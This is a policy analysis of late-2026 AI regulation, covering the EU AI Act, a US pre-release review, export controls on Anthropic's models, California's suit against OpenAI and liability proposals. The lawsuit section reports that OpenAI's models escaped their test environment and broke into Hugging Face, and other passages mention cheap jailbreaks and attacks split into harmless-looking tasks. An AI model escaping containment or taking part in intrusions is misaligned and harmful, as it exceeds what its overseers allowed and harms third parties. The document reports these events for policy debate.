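The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring particular precautions. Since August 2025 it has placed duties on companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them (including by attacking them), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk.

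A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply with the EU AI Act. Every company that signs it must assess four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The code's description of cyber offence includes automatically discovering vulnerabilities and writing exploits, so it can cover a model even if people still run the attacks. The code therefore fits the way criminals use AI now much better than SB 53 does.

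A company that signs the code has to judge the risk acceptable before release and send a report to the European Commission's AI Office. It doesn't have to wait for permission to release the model. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show that it complies with the Act.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. A change to the Act in July postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties concern particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and are separate from the duties on general-purpose models.

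The American counterpart is formally weaker. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for developers to give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release, and set up a clearinghouse for sharing information about vulnerabilities. The legal website Just Security notes that the order describes both arrangements as voluntary and disclaims any mandatory licensing. OpenAI said the same week that it would comply, according to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026).

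CSIS supports the 30-day review and wants reviewers to focus on dangerous capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and dangerous behaviour, such as manipulating the people who run the tests. It also wants the process to be as transparent as possible to companies and the public. However, the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In November The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it.

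A 30-day government review before a model's release can help defenders if the government passes the flaws the model finds to software makers, who gain a month to fix them. Otherwise, defenders without early access lose one of the four to seven months before open-weight models catch up. A company can avoid the delay by handing over the model while it finishes its own tests, but then the government reviews a model that may still change.

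### Limits on who may use a model

Ten days after the June order, the government used a compulsory power. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. The directive required Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026, *When AI Agents Attack*). Export law can apply to people inside the country because it may treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export. Anthropic probably disabled both models for everyone because it had no quick way to sort its customers by nationality. It restored them on 1 July.

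It was unclear at first whether this was a dispute with one company. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) wrote in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that this became clear within two weeks, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also ended up waiting for government approval. OpenAI had not planned to restrict the model. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reports that OpenAI paused the release at the White House's request and at first offered the model only to a handful of US companies and organisations that the White House had approved. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process "should become the long-term default".

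Critics from different political camps called this licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technology, said in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the June order had in practice created an involuntary approval system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress considers the later framework "voluntary" in name only. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

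The legal argument against calling the arrangement licensing is that no law requires a developer to get approval. Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully impose a permit system without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But a company that has just seen a rival lose its two best products has a strong reason to agree to a request. OpenAI changed its plans without an order, and that is better evidence than the legal argument. In June the arrangement worked like licensing, though without the published criteria, deadlines and right of appeal that a licensing law would normally provide.

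A ban by nationality is a crude protection against hacking because it shuts out users such as a hospital in Toronto but not American criminals. A foreign spy with a stolen American account can also get past it unless the provider checks identities. Under their own vetting schemes, companies at least ask what a customer does. The ban also made foreign governments worry about supply. Csernatoni and Pawlak want the EU to reduce its dependence on American models, partly because one government's order can cut off access overnight. European organisations that turn to open-weight models for that reason would be using those with the fewest safeguards.

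### Liability after harm

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests mainly on two older, general state laws. One forbids unfair and deceptive business practices, and the other lets the state act against a public nuisance, a danger that a business creates for the wider community. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

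The complaint argues that the attack was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were good at hacking, tested them in an environment they could escape from, and for several weeks ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned about the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. KQED reported that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests. If OpenAI had promised the public constant oversight, as the complaint says, its late discovery of the attack is damaging evidence.

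OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company says it has since published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from its instructions. Even if both claims are true, they do not settle the case, because a danger that all the labs share can still be a nuisance. A coalition of other states has also demanded answers from OpenAI. The Iowa Attorney General, a member of the coalition, says the company's conduct poses an imminent risk of substantial harm to their states.

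The suit concerns a developer's own tests, so a victory would push AI companies to seal their test environments and watch them more closely. It wouldn't decide whether a developer must pay when a customer uses its model to rob the pump company. That case would be much harder for the victim to win, because a criminal chose to attack, and the victim would have to prove which model he used and that better safeguards would have stopped him.

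### Duties on makers of ordinary software

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of hardware and software sold in the EU, including products like the pump company's gateway. It doesn't regulate AI models as such. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. The manufacturer must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

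The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers may not sell a product with a known exploitable vulnerability. They must ship it in a secure configuration and provide free security updates for at least five years in most cases. Where suitable, these updates must install automatically by default. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

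A gateway that the company buys in January 2028 would therefore normally get updates until at least January 2033. The duty to provide updates wouldn't cover the company's current gateway, because it applies to products already on the market only if the maker changes them substantially. The duty to report exploited flaws does cover older products, but it doesn't require the maker to patch them.

The reporting duty would also have done little to speed up the PHP repair. It applies once attackers are exploiting a flaw, and the first recorded attempt came only four days before the patch. Volunteers who write free software outside any business are exempt, and non-profits that support such projects have lighter duties and face no fines. That is fair to people who earn nothing from their code, but it does not ease the shortage of maintainers.

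The United States has no general law of this kind. CSIS describes US security requirements for critical infrastructure as fragmented and struggling to keep up with the technology.

### What different groups want next

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, five of the largest AI developers, have called for some form of regulation. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared their public positions and found a variety of proposals without clear rules. It also noted resistance from some competitors, advocates and governments.

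OpenAI has gone furthest in asking for legal requirements. In September it asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do, including testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and required evaluations before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Its October blueprint sets out security duties for developers, hosts and users. OpenAI also proposes stronger public bodies to test models before release, and wants governments to help labs coordinate the pace of development. It says rules should start now and tighten as capabilities grow.

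*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a larger role for government. Federal agencies would have six months to publish official hazard levels for AI, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs, with required safeguards for each level. One set of levels would cover cyberattacks. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, as they already do at big banks and nuclear power plants.

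The best reason for mandatory safeguards is that attackers can choose the provider with the weakest ones. In FAR.AI's tests, some leading models cost less than $300 to jailbreak. Improving the best-protected model does little to stop attackers who can use a weaker one, but a legal minimum would strengthen the weakest safeguards. Testing before release can also catch mistakes, such as the missing refusals that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra.

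Opponents worry more about who would hold the power than about the tests. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that an administration that controls a company's access to revenue can extract concessions, first for good purposes and later to control what a model may output. This fear is reasonable because the August framework is unpublished. Public criteria, a fixed deadline and a right to go to court would address much of it, and a statute could provide all three more easily than a private understanding with the White House.

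The case for limiting open-weight release is that nobody can recall published weights, so any check has to come before publication. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) treat an AI system's weights, training data, source code and computing power as separate components that a developer can open or close, so a government could delay the release of weights without restricting the rest.

The open models attackers favour come from China. An American or European limit on open models would bind Amazon and Cisco, whose models defenders also use, but leave DeepSeek free to publish. Such a limit could still matter later if a Western developer were about to publish a model stronger than any Chinese one. For now, it would hurt defenders more than attackers unless China agreed to a similar rule.

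Others prefer liability to licensing, because a developer knows more about its model than any official does. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and removes a 2% yearly chance that the model causes $400 million of damage to other people. The safeguard is worth having because it prevents an expected $8 million of damage a year. But a company that never pays for the damage saves $5 million a year by leaving the safeguard out. Liability makes the company bear the expected $8 million without requiring a regulator to approve anything.

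In hacking cases, liability often won't fall on the right company, because victims can rarely tell which model an attacker used and a court in California has little power over a developer in Beijing. Liability works much better for breakouts during testing, since the developer ran the agents itself and holds the records. It also works better alongside mandatory incident reports than in place of them, because victims can't sue over something nobody disclosed.

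The remaining position is to add no limits on models. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by a risk-intelligence company, warned that the June restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. The strongest practical argument against such restrictions is that if a customer in Brazil can't rely on an American model, a Chinese open one becomes more attractive, and its provider won't be checking for misuse.

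Dean Ball, then at the Foundation for American Innovation and now at OpenAI, wants courts to consider whether making, distributing and using frontier AI is constitutionally protected expression. In a post quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Ball conceded that people could reasonably worry about how such a ruling would affect the milder regulation he supports.

The case against new limits depends largely on attackers having equally good tools elsewhere, which they won't have until open models match GPT-6 Astra, perhaps early in 2027. CSIS also notes that the administration's belief that regulation would slow innovation "has not been substantiated". The case is therefore much stronger against bans on access than against requirements to test a model or report an incident, which cost a large company little.

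### Three cases

The table shows how each rule would have applied to three events if it had been in force at the time: the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, this autumn's attacks with open models, and Moonshot's publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026.

| Rule | 2025 campaign | Attacks with open models | Release of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| State disclosure laws | Little change | No | Probably not |
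| EU AI Act | Perhaps stronger safeguards | Little change | Perhaps a delay in the EU |
| US 30-day review | Perhaps stronger safeguards | No | No |
| US ban on foreign users | Only with identity checks | No | No |
| Liability for the developer | Perhaps faster monitoring | Hardly | Hardly |
| OpenAI's proposed duties on hosts | No | Only if hosts must also monitor customers | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Fewer weak products | Fewer weak products | No, but fewer targets for it |

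The campaign was a partial version of one of these tests. The EU's duties for new models took effect the month before Anthropic noticed the intruders, and Anthropic had said it would sign the code. The test was only partial because the Commission couldn't yet enforce the duties with fines.

A 30-day review would probably have exposed the weakness, since AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested that year. But a developer doesn't learn how to stop people from splitting an attack into innocent-looking tasks just by finding a jailbreak. The ban on foreigners would have added little by itself, because Anthropic already didn't offer Claude in China. Under SB 53, the company could have argued that the incident didn't count, because people had approved the main steps and the damage was far below $1 billion. Liability might have done more, by giving Anthropic a financial reason to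 catch the intruders before the first break-in.

Most of these rules can't be applied to attacks that use open models, because the developer is abroad, the attacker has a copy of the model, and no provider sees the requests. Duties on hosts are a partial exception, because the strongest open models need more computing power than most people own. OpenAI's proposal would affect these attacks only if legislators required hosts to monitor what customers do on their systems, not just to secure the systems themselves. Even then, attackers could move to a host in a country without the rule.

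The Cyber Resilience Act has the broadest effect because a well-built gateway resists attacks regardless of which model the attacker uses. The attackers in both cases relied largely on familiar weaknesses. Manufacturers are responsible for fixing some of these, such as insecure default settings, but not others, such as a password that an employee left exposed. The Act's timing is poor, however. Its main duties begin in December 2027, the year in which the NCSC expects open models to match today's best results, and companies will keep using older equipment for many years afterwards.

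Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the hardest case for Western governments. The state laws apply only to developers above certain sizes and wouldn't stop a release. The EU has more power. Its exemptions for open-source models don't cover those with systemic risk, so Moonshot would have to meet all the duties if it offered such a model in the EU, and the Commission could order a withdrawal. That might remove the model from European hosting companies, but people would still have the copies they had already downloaded.

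The James Madison Institute notes that the Chinese government holds a veto over which AI products its citizens may use. A government with that much control over its AI companies could presumably also have stopped or delayed Moonshot's release of the weights. Western governments can ask for a delay but can't impose one. They can, however, test the model and warn people without Moonshot's agreement. AISI and CAISI did this for Kimi K3 before the planned publication date, but AISI's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro came 34 days after the weights were published.
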